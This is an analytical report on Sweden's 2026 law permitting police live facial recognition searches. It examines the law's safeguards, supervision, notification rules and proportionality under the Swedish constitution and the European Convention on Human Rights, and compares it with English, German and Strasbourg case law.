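### The assessment before first use

Section 3 of the Act, in Svensk författningssamling, requires the Police Authority and the Security Service to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it for the first time. The assessment must follow Article 27 of the AI Act and cover:

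- how the police will use the system in their work
- how long and how often they intend to use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what specific harm those groups may suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the police will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

A serious assessment of a face search would include error rates for different groups at the match threshold the police plan to use, and details of where a person can complain after a mistaken stop.

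The police must send the result to IMY. They must normally also make a data protection assessment under the Criminal Data Act (2018:1177), which governs how Swedish authorities handle personal data when they fight crime. If the assessment shows a special risk to privacy, the police must consult IMY well before the first search so that it can object in time.

The Institute for Human Rights (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) wanted the court or prosecutor to check that the police had made the assessment. Its *Remissvar Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid (Ds 2025:7)* (2025) called the lack of such a check very remarkable. The government replied in its November 2025 draft that the AI Act does not require one. It also cited the European Commission's guidelines, under which the assessment is general and each permit application describes the particular case.

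This explains why a judge does not need to study the whole assessment every time, but the institute had asked only for a check that it existed. Article 5(2) of the AI Act allows a search to be authorised only if the police have completed the assessment, and a judge could confirm that with one question.

It is unclear whether the police have completed theirs. The Act does not require them to publish it, although Civil Rights Defenders wanted public access. The government answered that anyone can request the document under the ordinary rules on public access and secrecy. But the reform also added a rule that, as the draft describes it, makes information about face searches secret if its release can be assumed to harm planned measures or future operations. That could justify withholding camera positions, but hardly the error rates for women and men.

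The Left and Green parties asked for compulsory, recurring risk analyses. The Swedish Act requires only one, before first use, but Article 27 requires the police to update it when it becomes outdated. A new version of the software should therefore lead the police to re-examine the error rates, although they decide for themselves when an update is due.

### What IMY can do with a report

*Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires the authority that starts a search to make the report. The report must include the information required by Articles 5(4) and 5(6) of the AI Act and mention if the police began without a permit. Those articles focus on permit decisions and their outcomes, and exclude sensitive operational data. Unless the Commission's reporting template requires more, the police do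 not have to tell IMY how many faces they scanned, what threshold they used or how many false alerts they received. The ordinance sets no deadline for the report.

IMY receives the reports as both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:975) med instruktion för Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* (2026). The government chose IMY because it was already familiar with police data and camera surveillance.

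A report can lead to an inspection. The Criminal Data Act allows IMY to demand information, order the police to correct or stop unlawful processing, and impose a fine. As Nordborg noted in the Left Party's motion, IMY criticised the police in 2021 for breaking the Act by using Clearview AI, an American service that compares faces with pictures collected from the internet. IMY fined them 2.5 million kronor.

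IMY cannot revoke a permit, but it could end a search in practice by ordering the police to stop processing data. IMY named law enforcement tools as one of its priorities for 2026, according to MLex's *Swedish privacy watchdog to focus on AI, child protection, law enforcement*. If the government's forecast of about 1,000 applications a year is right, IMY will have to choose which searches to inspect. The number of false alerts would be an obvious basis for choosing, but the ordinance does not expressly require the police to report it.

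IMY must also report to the Commission every year on how Sweden has used the technology. The Commission then publishes reports based on combined figures from the member states. These reports may show, for instance, that Swedish courts refuse fewer applications than courts elsewhere, but not whether a particular search was justified.

### What the police must delete

The government explained in its draft that, after a refused or unjustified urgent search, the police must delete the results of the AI processing but may keep the camera footage if they collected it lawfully under other rules. For example, they could delete every match from a railway station and keep the footage of everyone who walked through it.

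The Chancellor of Justice also suggested barring the police from using the information against anyone in a criminal investigation. Swedish law has such a bar for certain other measures when a court finds there were no grounds for them. The government objected that a similar rule here would stop the police from using footage they had not obtained through the face search.

Parliament could have avoided that problem with a narrower rule that barred the match, and anything found through it, from being used as evidence but left the original footage available. Under the Act, if the police find a man through an unjustified search and discover a pistol when they arrest him, they must delete the match, but the Act does not stop them from using the pistol as evidence. The police therefore lose little by starting a search without good grounds.

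### Passers-by and false matches

The Act has no deletion rule for searches with a valid permit, so general data protection law applies. Under the Criminal Data Act, the police may process biometric data only when absolutely necessary for the purpose. Once the system has compared a passer-by with the wanted person and found no match, the police no longer need the face template and should delete it at once. An express time limit would have been easier for IMY to enforce.

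Deciding what to delete is harder after a false match. The person concerned may want every trace removed, but the police may need a record to explain the stop, and IMY needs one to learn how often the system is wrong. The police could keep the time, the similarity score and the outcome, and delete the face template.

A person whom the system has wrongly matched can ask the police to correct, delete or restrict the data, appeal if they refuse, and seek damages for unlawful processing. These rights mainly help people whom officers have stopped. If an operator dismisses the alert on screen, the person will probably never know.

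Article 5(3) of the AI Act also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. IMY suggested repeating this ban in the Swedish Act for clarity. Parliament did not include it, but the AI Act applies directly, so the police still need more than an alert to make such a decision.

Other rules limit which staff can see the data and require automatic logs of how they use it. A separate police data act sets maximum storage times, but it does not apply when the police enforce a sentence. The government declined to extend the act to such cases because it could not foresee all the effects. Searches for convicted people therefore have fewer specific data rules than searches for suspects, although the cameras scan the same crowds.

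IMY also doubted whether the Criminal Data Act allowed the searches without an amendment. That act bans searches that use sensitive data to select a group of people, and IMY wanted an exemption for live facial recognition. The government considered an exemption unnecessary because the system does not search a register, and because it had concluded in earlier legislative work that facial recognition software does not select people in that way. The government's interpretation is reasonable for a search for one particular person, but an exemption would have been safer because IMY supervises these searches.

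### Who is told about a search

A prosecutor must notify anyone the police have located or identified through a live search in a criminal investigation or prosecution. The notice must state the purpose, time and area of the search.

| Person | Must a prosecutor notify them? |
|---|---|
| Someone found in an investigation or prosecution | Yes, with exceptions |
| Someone sought in an investigation but not found | No |
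| Someone sought in order to prevent a crime | No |
| Someone sought in order to enforce a sentence | No |
| A passer-by | No |
| Someone the system wrongly matched | Probably not |

The last answer depends on whether a person has been "identified" when the system mistakes them for someone else. Such a person has not been identified in the ordinary sense of the word.

The Prosecution Authority opposed any duty to notify, arguing that it would take up resources and that a face search is less intrusive than secret surveillance. The government kept the duty because notification lets people react to a search they consider wrong and may make applicants more careful. But it narrowed the duty proposed in the memorandum, which also covered convicted people and people the police had looked for but not found. The government thought those who had not been found would be hard to reach and had suffered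 a smaller intrusion.

A prosecutor does not have to give notice if the person already knows, has died or remains unidentified, or if notice would clearly serve no purpose. The prosecutor must wait if giving notice would harm the purpose of the search or if secrecy applies, for instance to protect an investigation, foreign relations or another person's privacy.

If the person still cannot be notified 18 months after the search ended, the prosecutor must make a final decision. The prosecutor must notify the person if the obstacles have gone; otherwise, the person will never be told. In the Malmö example, if the cameras had found the suspect on the evening of 14 January 2027, the final decision would be due in mid-July 2028. By then the suspect would probably have learned about the search from the case file.

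Under the rules on secret surveillance, a prosecutor who does not notify someone must inform the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection. The Act has no such requirement for face searches, so no outside body automatically learns that a prosecutor has decided not to notify someone.

The Left and Green parties wanted notice after preventive searches too, as the Chancellor of Justice had suggested. In the Greens' motion, Westerlund argued that a state governed by law should not expand surveillance without clear rules for informing people and reviewing the surveillance afterwards. The Justice Committee (Justitieutskottet) repeated the government's reply that intelligence work is forward-looking and general, and that a duty to notify could defeat the purpose of that work, would need many exceptions and would often lead to long delays.

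That is a good reason to delay notice, but the Act already has rules for delay and for a final decision after 18 months. Describing the work as general also fits poorly here, because a preventive search must concern a particular person and an imminent crime. Some cases would have to remain secret to protect an informant, but the existing exceptions could cover them. People the police wrongly suspected of planning a crime have a particular interest in notice, since there may never be a trial where they could learn of the search.

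The government's objection to notifying passers-by individually is convincing. The police would have to identify everyone in the crowd to contact them, which would be more intrusive than the search itself. Civil Rights Defenders proposed signs or a digital service instead, but the government thought general information, for example on an authority's website, was enough. Signs could warn the wanted person. A public list of past searches would avoid this if the police delayed publication, and Greater Manchester Police already keep such a list.

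In *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, Parliamentary Ombudsman Lennerbrant (2025) wrote that the safeguards seemed acceptable for people named in a permit, but thought the memorandum had not sufficiently examined the effects on everyone else. Even people who receive a notice cannot use it to have the permit reviewed, and can only challenge how the police handled their data.

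### The postponed high-risk requirements

The government also counted the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems among the safeguards. These rules apply to systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the act, including remote biometric identification. According to Justitieutskottet, their requirements include risk management and documentation, which help limit wrong and discriminatory results.

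The EU has postponed most of these rules. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Council of the EU gave final approval to the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, ComplexDiscovery reported, two days before the Swedish Act took effect. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

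Swedish police may therefore use the technology for 17 months before safeguards that the government relied on take effect. The wait may be longer for a system already in use by then, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The government had noted in its November draft that the EU was discussing a delay, but in May 2026 the committee still listed the requirements as protection without mentioning the delay.

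The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the rules on training data, accuracy and human oversight. One rule normally requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Until that rule applies, the AI Act does not prevent a single operator from sending officers in response to a match.

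The postponement does not affect Article 5, which contains the EU ban and the conditions for exceptions to it. The police still need a permit, must meet the test of strict necessity and must report each search. They must also still make the impact assessment, because although Article 27 is among the postponed provisions, Article 5(2) and the Swedish Act each require it separately. Under the Commission's guidelines, which the government cited in its draft, police should also follow Article 27 until the high-risk rules are in force.

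It is less clear whether the delay covers registration in the EU database. The registration rule, Article 49, appears to fall outside the delay because it is in section 5 of the chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in section 1. The corresponding Swedish requirement, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), takes effect only when the government decides. The public would learn little from registration in any case, because police systems go into a part of the database that is closed to the public.

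### What a review in 2029 would have to count

The government plans to follow up on the law through an inquiry or by assigning the task to an agency. It wants to wait about three years so that there is enough material for firm conclusions. The Justice Committee treated the follow-up as a reason to reject a five-year limit on the law, but the two would have worked well together. A review starting in mid-2029 would leave two years before a five-year law expired, enough time for an inquiry to report and parliament to vote.

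Besides false matches and effects on different groups, Westerlund wanted an evaluation to cover how often police used the technology, in what situations and with what results, as well as proportionality, notice and supervision. To answer those questions, the police and prosecutors would need to record at least:

- applications, refusals and unjustified urgent searches, for each purpose
- the area, duration, match threshold and number of faces scanned in each search
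- correct, false and unresolved alerts, and how many innocent people officers stopped
- how many wanted people the police found, and what other leads they had
- how many notices prosecutors sent, postponed or finally decided not to send

Information about other leads would help show whether the police needed a live search. Reviewers could also compare similar cases with and without one, and examine whether searching recorded footage would have been enough.

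Even complete records might not show whether the system treats groups equally. Suppose the police carry out 2,000 searches in three years and scan 200,000 faces in each. At a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, they would get about four false alerts, far too few to compare groups. At 1 in a million they would get about 400, but they would have wrongly flagged hundreds of people before the review began. A controlled test with volunteers would give an earlier answer and also measure missed matches.

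Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter had recommended a pilot phase under independent supervision before regular use, with researchers and civil society allowed to examine the algorithms. The government instead stressed that the police should follow up regularly once they start using the technology. The Act does not require the police to do this or to keep the figures that the review will need.

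## Whether the law is proportionate

The Swedish constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both set conditions for when the state may scan a crowd to find a wanted person. A review in 2029 may show how many wanted people the cameras found, but it cannot settle whether the scanning meets those conditions.

### The constitution and the Convention

Sweden's central constitutional document is the Instrument of Government (*regeringsformen*). Since 2011, its chapter 2, section 6 has protected everyone against significant state intrusions into their privacy that occur without consent and involve surveillance or mapping of their circumstances. An officer's glance at a passer-by clearly falls below that threshold, while a search that follows a suspect around a city for a month almost certainly crosses it. It is less clear whether the system crosses it when it compares a passer-by's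 face and discards it within a second.

Parliament may limit this right under sections 20 and 21 of the same chapter, but only by statute and for a purpose that is acceptable in a democratic society. The limit may never go further than necessary for that purpose, or so far that it threatens the free formation of opinion. Applying the test therefore means comparing the law with its stated aim.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state that interferes with it needs a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will act, with safeguards against abuse. The interference must also serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), about police keeping the DNA and fingerprints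 of people who had not been convicted, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state claiming a pioneer role in a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the technology's benefits and private life. The Convention is part of Swedish law, and the Instrument of Government forbids statutes that conflict with it.

The government concluded that the Act passes both tests. According to Justitieutskottet, it relied on the requirements of absolute necessity and proportionality, the permits, the notices and the supervision. On the Convention, it pointed to the limited purposes and to the restraint with which the police must use the technology. These reasons concern how the law limits each search, and much less how much crime the power would prevent, which any proportionality test must also consider. Andersson and colleagues objected that the claimed benefits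 lacked evidence, and Justitiekanslern, the Chancellor of Justice, did not think the memorandum's analysis was sufficient to support its proposals.

Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter rejected the whole proposal as an impermissible restriction of rights. Advokatsamfundet did not object to a national law as such, since the AI Act provides for one, but insisted that it stay within the EU exception and be necessary and proportionate.

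Swedish courts must refuse to apply a provision that conflicts with the constitution. A district court could face the question of whether this law does so whenever a prosecutor applies for a permit, but nobody would be there to argue against the prosecutor. A challenge is more likely to come from a defendant whom the police found through a face search, or from a bystander who sues after a mistaken stop.

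### The Council on Legislation's objection

One of the Council's tasks is to examine how a draft law relates to the constitution. According to Liljeberg's motion for the Centre Party, the Council found that the draft went considerably further than necessary to counter serious violent crime, above all shootings and explosions in criminal circles. The Council also pointed out, according to the motion, that the law as drafted could not be confined to the most serious crimes and would apply more widely than the government described.

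The motion argues for rejecting the bill, and it goes beyond these two findings. Liljeberg wrote that the law fails a basic proportionality test and therefore breaches the constitution. The motion presents this as following from the Council's finding, without clearly attributing it to the judges. Its complaints about appeals, case law and the supervisory authorities' limited insight seem to be the party's own. The finding that the draft goes further than its aim requires is still serious, because it closely matches the constitutional condition.

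The draft's contents help explain the finding. It opened by discussing gang shootings, but it also let police search for trafficking victims, people with a community sentence and people suspected of environmental crime, an Annex II offence. Few of those searches would involve a gang shooting. Yet the rule on suspects did not cover people who only carried an illegal gun.

A government can respond to such an objection by narrowing the law or by defending a wider aim. A wider aim would not have been hard to defend, since few people oppose finding a kidnapped child. According to the committee, the bill does describe crime in general as a threat to democratic society. But each added aim needs its own reasons, and the threat from gangs cannot justify a live search for someone who has stopped turning up for community service.

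The text changed little after the Council's review. The November 2025 draft allowed preventive searches when there was an imminent danger of a serious crime against "people's life or safety". The Act, as published in Svensk författningssamling, requires an imminent risk of a serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety. Limiting safety to physical safety brings the rule closer to the EU exception. But none of the late changes narrowed the list of offences or the group of convicted people, so the Act keeps most of what the Council reportedly criticised in the draft.

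Parliament was free to disagree with the Council, but the Justice Committee did not mention the Council when it answered the Centre Party. The committee repeated that organised crime can justify a larger intrusion. That is a reason for a strong power against organised crime, but not for extending the power beyond it.

### Does a search collect anything new?

The government's case that the intrusion is small depends largely on the claim that a live search collects no new information, since the cameras film anyway. The government also relied on this claim when it described the method as ordinary police work and left out public representatives, so those choices are harder to justify if the claim is wrong.

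The committee is right that a search captures no new pictures, since it does not add cameras or extend the view of existing ones. But the committee also describes the processing as generating a result that police can use to locate or identify the person they want. Police would not need the search if they already had that information.

Suppose the police have a day's footage from a station camera, showing 40,000 travellers, nearly all of them strangers. Searching it may tell them that one named man crossed the main hall at 17.12, but to find him the system has to compute a face template for every traveller whose face it can use. Andersson and colleagues wrote that the argument about already available material trivialises the intrusion, and they wanted the law to treat the method like a coercive measure.

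Supporters can answer that a facial template exists only for a moment and that nobody looks at it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument about number plates in 2008, when it held that a camera did not interfere with a driver's rights if the system checked the plate against a wanted list, found nothing and deleted the data at once. The court abandoned that position in December 2018, in a case from Bavaria. It held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system reads, including those it clears, because the state checks them all to find a few.

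The German court accepted that number-plate checks could be lawful and examined whether the reasons for them were good enough. The ruling does not bind Sweden, but its approach is more convincing than the Swedish government's. A court should count fast deletion in the police's favour because it reduces the intrusion, but the scan still needs to be justified. Face scans are also harder to avoid than number-plate checks, since a driver can leave the car at home.

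### The comparison with secret surveillance

The government also argued that a face search intrudes less than secret surveillance because it does not disclose what anyone says. This is usually true for the person named in the permit. A phone tap can let the police hear a suspect's conversations with his wife and his doctor, whereas a face search shows them where he is. But if the cameras follow him to a cancer clinic or a mosque, the police may also learn about his health or religion.

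Besides the suspect, a phone tap affects the people who talk to him, but a live facial recognition search in a station affects everyone who walks through it. It is hard to decide how much weight to give an intrusion that is very small for each person but affects very many people.

In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that police use of live facial recognition had a negligible effect on the privacy of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. South Wales Police had scanned the crowd while he was on a busy shopping street, and again when he was at a protest. The court also held that a negligible effect does not become more serious because many other people experience it, since assessing proportionality requires judgment rather than multiplying the effect by the number of people. Bridges won his case on other grounds, but this part of the ruling favours the Swedish government.

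The EU legislature was more concerned. Recital 32 of the AI Act describes live identification as particularly intrusive because it may affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and indirectly discourage people from assembling. One claimant can hardly prove these effects on the public as a whole by describing one afternoon in Cardiff. A court hearing a single complaint may therefore have good reason to leave them aside, but a parliament legislating for more than ten million people has no good reason to do so.

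In September 2024, commenting on the inquiry into police cameras, Parliamentary Ombudsman Lennerbrant stressed that live facial recognition would inevitably mean some loss of privacy, and that later legislative work had to take careful account of it. He repeated the point when he later received the memorandum on facial recognition.

### Cameras approved before the Act

Anyone who puts up a camera under the Camera Surveillance Act must first weigh the need for it against people's privacy, taking into account any plan to use facial recognition. The government gave this as a further reason to consider the intrusion acceptable, saying that in those cases the law protects privacy from the moment the camera goes up.

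This cannot work for most older cameras. Sweden had no law on live face searches in 2022, and from February 2025 the EU ban applied as well. An authority that approved a camera in 2022 to deter drug dealing in a square, for example, would not have expected the camera to be used for such searches. It would have weighed the benefits of ordinary filming against the loss of privacy, so its conclusion would not cover live face searches.

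The argument is stronger for a camera that the police put up after July 2026 with face searches in mind. Even then, the police can weigh such searches only in general terms, because they do not yet know whether they will be looking for a murderer or an absconding burglar, or whether the area it films will be empty or full of demonstrators.

The Act does not require a new assessment before the police first use an older camera for a live search, so the prosecutor or court considering the permit has to weigh the search against the privacy of the people in the square. Section 5 provides for this, because it protects "any other opposing interest" as well as the interests of the person the police are looking for. If a judge accepted that privacy had been dealt with when an older camera was installed, nobody would have weighed the live search against bystanders' privacy.

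### Protests, worship and meetings with journalists

The Instrument of Government also protects the freedoms of expression, assembly, demonstration and worship. People who stay at home because they think the cameras will recognise them can lose some of the value of these freedoms, even if no officer stops them. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter warned of this effect on meetings and demonstrations. JO wrote that live facial recognition may give the population a more general feeling of being watched, and that individuals might conceivably hold back as a result. The government answered that the restriction does not go so far that it threatens the free formation of opinion, and the Justice Committee agreed.

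The Act does not let police search for people because they demonstrate, and taking part in a protest is not an Annex II offence. But sabotage is an Annex II offence, and it carries up to four years in prison in Sweden. In 2022, Swedish prosecutors brought that charge against climate activists who had blocked a motorway near Stockholm. A protester whom the police reasonably suspect of sabotage could therefore become the subject of a live search. Police might look for him at the next protest, where the cameras would also scan all the other participants. The Act does not rule out such a search, although a court could refuse the permit as disproportionate, and probably should for a non-violent road blockade.

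The Act also doesn't protect particular places, whereas Swedish rules on hidden microphones forbid the police to bug premises such as newsrooms, law offices or rooms for confession. A face search outside a newspaper's entrance can show who goes in, even though it records no conversation. That matters because the Swedish constitution protects the anonymity of journalists' sources and generally forbids public authorities to try to find out who they are. The Swedish Union of Journalists (Journalistförbundet) commented on the proposal for live searches and then on the plan for searches of recorded footage, in *Remiss av PM, Ds 2025:32, Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI* (2026). A ban on live searches directed at newsroom entrances and places of worship, with an exception for immediate danger to life, would have hindered the police little.

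How many people would change their behaviour is uncertain. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor's office, published a survey of about 1,100 Londoners. More than half found police use of live facial recognition acceptable, but 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. That is a large share, though people often go to events they said they would avoid. London's watchlists also contain thousands of people, which may worry a young person more than a search for a single murder suspect would.

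A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured behaviour rather than intentions, though only online. He tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism over 32 months. After newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, views fell by a fifth or more. Changes in the news could also have contributed to the fall, since they affect interest in terrorism, although Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects. The study supports the idea that people avoid lawful activities when they think the state is watching, but it cannot be used to estimate how many Swedes would stay away from a demonstration.

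A permit for one named person does less to prevent this than one might hope. The court knows whom the police are looking for, where, and until when, but the people in the area do not. They may know only that the cameras can recognise them. Better public information about past searches would help, and it would restrict the police less than a new limit on their powers.

### A protester in the Moscow metro

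The European Court of Human Rights ruled on police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* on 4 July 2023. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin. They arrested him in the metro a week after the journey, and he said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about 280 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

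Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Strasbourg court nevertheless accepted that they had used it, partly because it was hard to explain otherwise how they had identified him so quickly, and partly because the Russian government did not expressly deny it. The court unanimously found violations of Article 8 and of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

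On privacy, the court doubted that the vague Russian rules provided a proper legal basis. It also held that states need detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody. Using such intrusive methods against a peaceful protester did not meet a pressing social need.

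The Glukhin judgment does not prove that Sweden's Act breaches the Convention, because the Act differs from the Russian rules on nearly every point that decided the case. Under the Act, failing to announce a protest could never justify a search. An independent prosecutor or a court must approve the search of a named person, usually in advance, and the police must report it to IMY. Someone in Glukhin's position would also have a better chance of learning what had happened, at least if the search was part of a criminal investigation.

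The judgment does, however, weaken the government's argument about new information. Glukhin's pictures were already on a public channel and the metro's cameras were already filming, but the court still treated the processing as a serious interference with his private life. The judgment also makes some Swedish searches harder to defend than others. A court-approved search for a murderer at three stations probably meets even the highest level of justification. A search to prevent a planned beating, with no lawyer to oppose it and no notice afterwards, would be much harder for Sweden to justify in Strasbourg.

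### Who and where: the English cases

Bridges won in 2020 mainly because the Court of Appeal found that unclear rules left the police too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. British police had no statute specifically for the technology and relied on their general powers and their own policies.

A second English case concerned where police can use live facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears* reported on the challenge by Shaun Thompson, the volunteer whom London police stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy put virtually no limits on where it could send its cameras. If police can choose almost any busy street, people cannot foresee where the system will scan them, and a written policy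 does little to prevent arbitrary choices.

Anya Proops, who represented the police, compared finding wanted people in a large city to looking for stray needles in an enormous haystack. According to Biometric Update's *UK government defending police use of facial recognition*, she called the invasion of privacy minimal because the system automatically deletes the data of people who are not on the watchlist. Her comparison fairly describes why the police want the technology, but it also illustrates the objection that the system has to scan everyone's face to find the few people who are wanted.

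In 2026 the Divisional Court ruled on whether the London force's use of real-time facial recognition was lawful, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026) discussed what other public bodies could learn from the ruling. Live searches continued in Britain after the ruling, and the railway police's trial ran until September. In November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

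The Swedish Act leaves the police much less freedom than the London policy does. It requires a permit for one particular person, so officers cannot fill a list with thousands of names, and it limits each permit to an area no larger than absolutely necessary. Swedish police have to explain why that person is likely to be in a particular place, such as a station, while a London commander could choose a place because of its general crime rate.

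The protection weakens as the area grows. If a permit covers a whole city, its residents are in much the same position as Thompson and Carlo described, and a nationwide permit, which the government has mentioned, would put the whole country in that position. Each permit is for one person, but many permits can be in force at once. With 1,000 applications a year, all approved, and permits lasting two weeks on average, nearly 40 searches would be running at any time. If many of them covered the same stations, commuters there would be checked against something close to a British watchlist, although a judge or prosecutor would have examined every name on it.

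### Many powers at once

No single permit decision can take account of that, and legislation has the same problem on a larger scale. Justitiekanslern pointed out that Sweden had been running several parallel projects to extend secret surveillance. Whether one proposal is proportionate depends partly on the others, since proposals that are each defensible alone may together go too far. He added that parliament cannot solve this by referring to earlier assessments, because finding a large intrusion justified in one law does not set the standard for the next.

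The government several times justified the law by pointing to intrusions on privacy that Sweden already allows. It noted that people's interest in "not being seen" already has to yield under the rules on camera surveillance. It defended prosecutors' permits by comparing facial recognition with DNA-based genealogy, in which police look for an offender through relatives' DNA. Sweden has allowed that method in some investigations since July 2025. The government also compared the intrusion with secret monitoring of phone data. Each comparison may be accurate, but together they make past losses of privacy a reason to accept another.

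Civil Rights Defenders argued that a state governed by law should not restrict rights without analysing how the restrictions together affect privacy, and warned that restrictions become normal and then escalate. A series of reforms does not prove the prediction of escalation, since Parliament may have had a good reason for each one. The lack of analysis is easier to establish, because the Justice Committee dismissed the objections to the bill by weighing the Act against organised crime, without discussing what it would add to the powers the police already had.

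Justitiedepartementet's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) would regulate face searches in recorded material by police and customs officers, with a planned start in January 2027. A prosecutor would decide on permits, and the ministry saw no need to notify anyone afterwards. Suppose a court refuses a live search for a suspect because too many people would pass the cameras. The police might then ask a prosecutor for permission to search the same cameras' recordings the next morning. That search could be reasonable, but the court's refusal would protect the crowd much less than one would think from reading the Act alone.

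Legislators can examine surveillance powers in combination. In its 2010 judgment on telephone data, the German Federal Constitutional Court told legislators to consider all the data that the state already collects or can demand before they add to it. German scholars developed this into a "surveillance account", and the federal government later commissioned researchers to draw one up. A Swedish version could list what the police can learn about one person's day from cameras, number plates, phones and faces, who has to approve each step, and how often police use the powers together. This would show members of parliament how far they had already extended surveillance, but not where the limit should be.

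The government has instead continued to work on one power at a time. Regeringskansliet's *Förbättrade möjligheter för kamerabevakning* (2026) announced on 3 July, two days after the Act took effect, that an inquiry would map the rules on camera surveillance and propose ways to make it easier to use. More cameras would let the police run live face searches in more places without any change to the Act, which parliament had judged proportionate in May.

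## What has happened since July 2026

The police have had the power since 1 July 2026, but it is unclear how much they have used it. In the latest detailed news, from 10 August, Gräsberg reported that police in southern Sweden would start using it in the autumn. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of the number of searches, any arrest that the police credit to the system, any permit or refusal, or any decision by IMY about a search.

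The police may have started late, or started and said little. The government expected about 500 applications a year at first, which would mean roughly 200 by early December if police across the country had begun on 1 July. If only one region had begun, two or three months later, there would be far fewer to report. Prosecutors can also delay telling a suspect about a search, so the first cases may not become public until they reach trial.

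IMY should know whether the searches have begun, because the ordinance in Svensk författningssamling requires the police to report every use. A criminal could learn almost nothing from the number of reports, so IMY could probably release it on request without harming an investigation.

### The hope of catching contract killers

Jimmy Lindin, who heads a police section for camera surveillance and analysis, told the local radio station P4 Malmöhus that he hoped to arrest more people who carry out contract killings. According to Gräsberg, he said the police would be much faster in those cases and would probably catch the perpetrator.

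The Act is well suited to contract killings because it covers both murder and preparation for murder. The gunman may also come from another town, in which case local officers will not recognize him. If an informant has named him, or a camera near the scene has filmed him without a mask, a live search at the stations could find him before he leaves.

But the police need that name or picture first, so the software cannot look for a masked man whom nobody has identified. Even when they have a picture, the suspect has to walk past a suitable camera, and in the British tests the software recognised between half and nine-tenths of the people it was looking for. Lindin's "probably" is a forecast by someone about to receive a new tool, and no published Swedish trial supports it. A live search will also do less against the people who order the killings, because they don't need to be near the scene.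 The police would have to reach them through the gunman's phone or testimony.

### The cameras

The government wants the police to have at least 5,000 cameras by the end of 2027, according to Justitiedepartementet's *Presentationsbilder från pressträff den 28 november 2025 om nya verktyg till brottsbekämpningen* (2025). It is unclear how many they have now. In June 2026, *Nu kopplas övervakningskamerorna till AI*, in the left-wing weekly Flamman, put the number of public surveillance cameras in the thousands and predicted that AI would be connected to them that summer. That figure does not separate police cameras from those of other operators. The plan for an autumn start in the south suggests that the connection is happening more gradually than the article predicted.

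Five thousand cameras would be about one for every 2,100 inhabitants. Few will be equally good at recognising faces. If each covered a strip 1.5 metres wide, as a two-megapixel camera does at the recommended resolution, their combined coverage would be 7.5 kilometres wide. A camera at the top of an escalator can capture nearly everyone who uses it. For a live search, 50 cameras at well-chosen doors may be more useful than 1,000 on poorly located poles.

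Since 1 April 2025, municipalities and regions have no longer needed a permit from IMY to film a public place. The police have not needed one since 2020. The change saves municipalities months of waiting, but IMY no longer sees their plans in advance and may learn of a poorly justified camera only from a complaint or an inspection.

A permit under the Act covers an area, and Svensk författningssamling does not require it to list the cameras there, so connecting a camera to the face search does not require a separate decision. The police need a live feed from each camera to the computers that run the software, and pictures good enough to compare. With their own cameras, this is mostly a technical job. With a camera owned by a transport company or a shopping centre, they also need the owner's cooperation or a legal power to demand the footage, and a connection that delivers it within seconds.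 Many cameras in railway stations, where a live search could be most useful, do not belong to the police.

The government has been working on that problem since at least 2024. Justitiedepartementet's *Förbättrade möjligheter för polisen att använda kamerabevakning* (2024) listed three tasks for Kazimir Åberg's camera inquiry: more effective use of number-plate recognition, an analysis of facial recognition, and simpler police access to footage from other operators' cameras. If the police get live access to those cameras, the number available for face searches could grow well beyond 5,000 without the police buying any more.

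### The software and its supplier

In June 2026, three weeks before the Act took effect, Flamman asked the police whether they would buy a new system or extend an existing one, and who would supply it. The police replied that they could not yet answer, and that a national unit for developing crime-fighting methods was still working on it with police lawyers and IT staff. The supplier, the cost and any test results still do not appear to be public.

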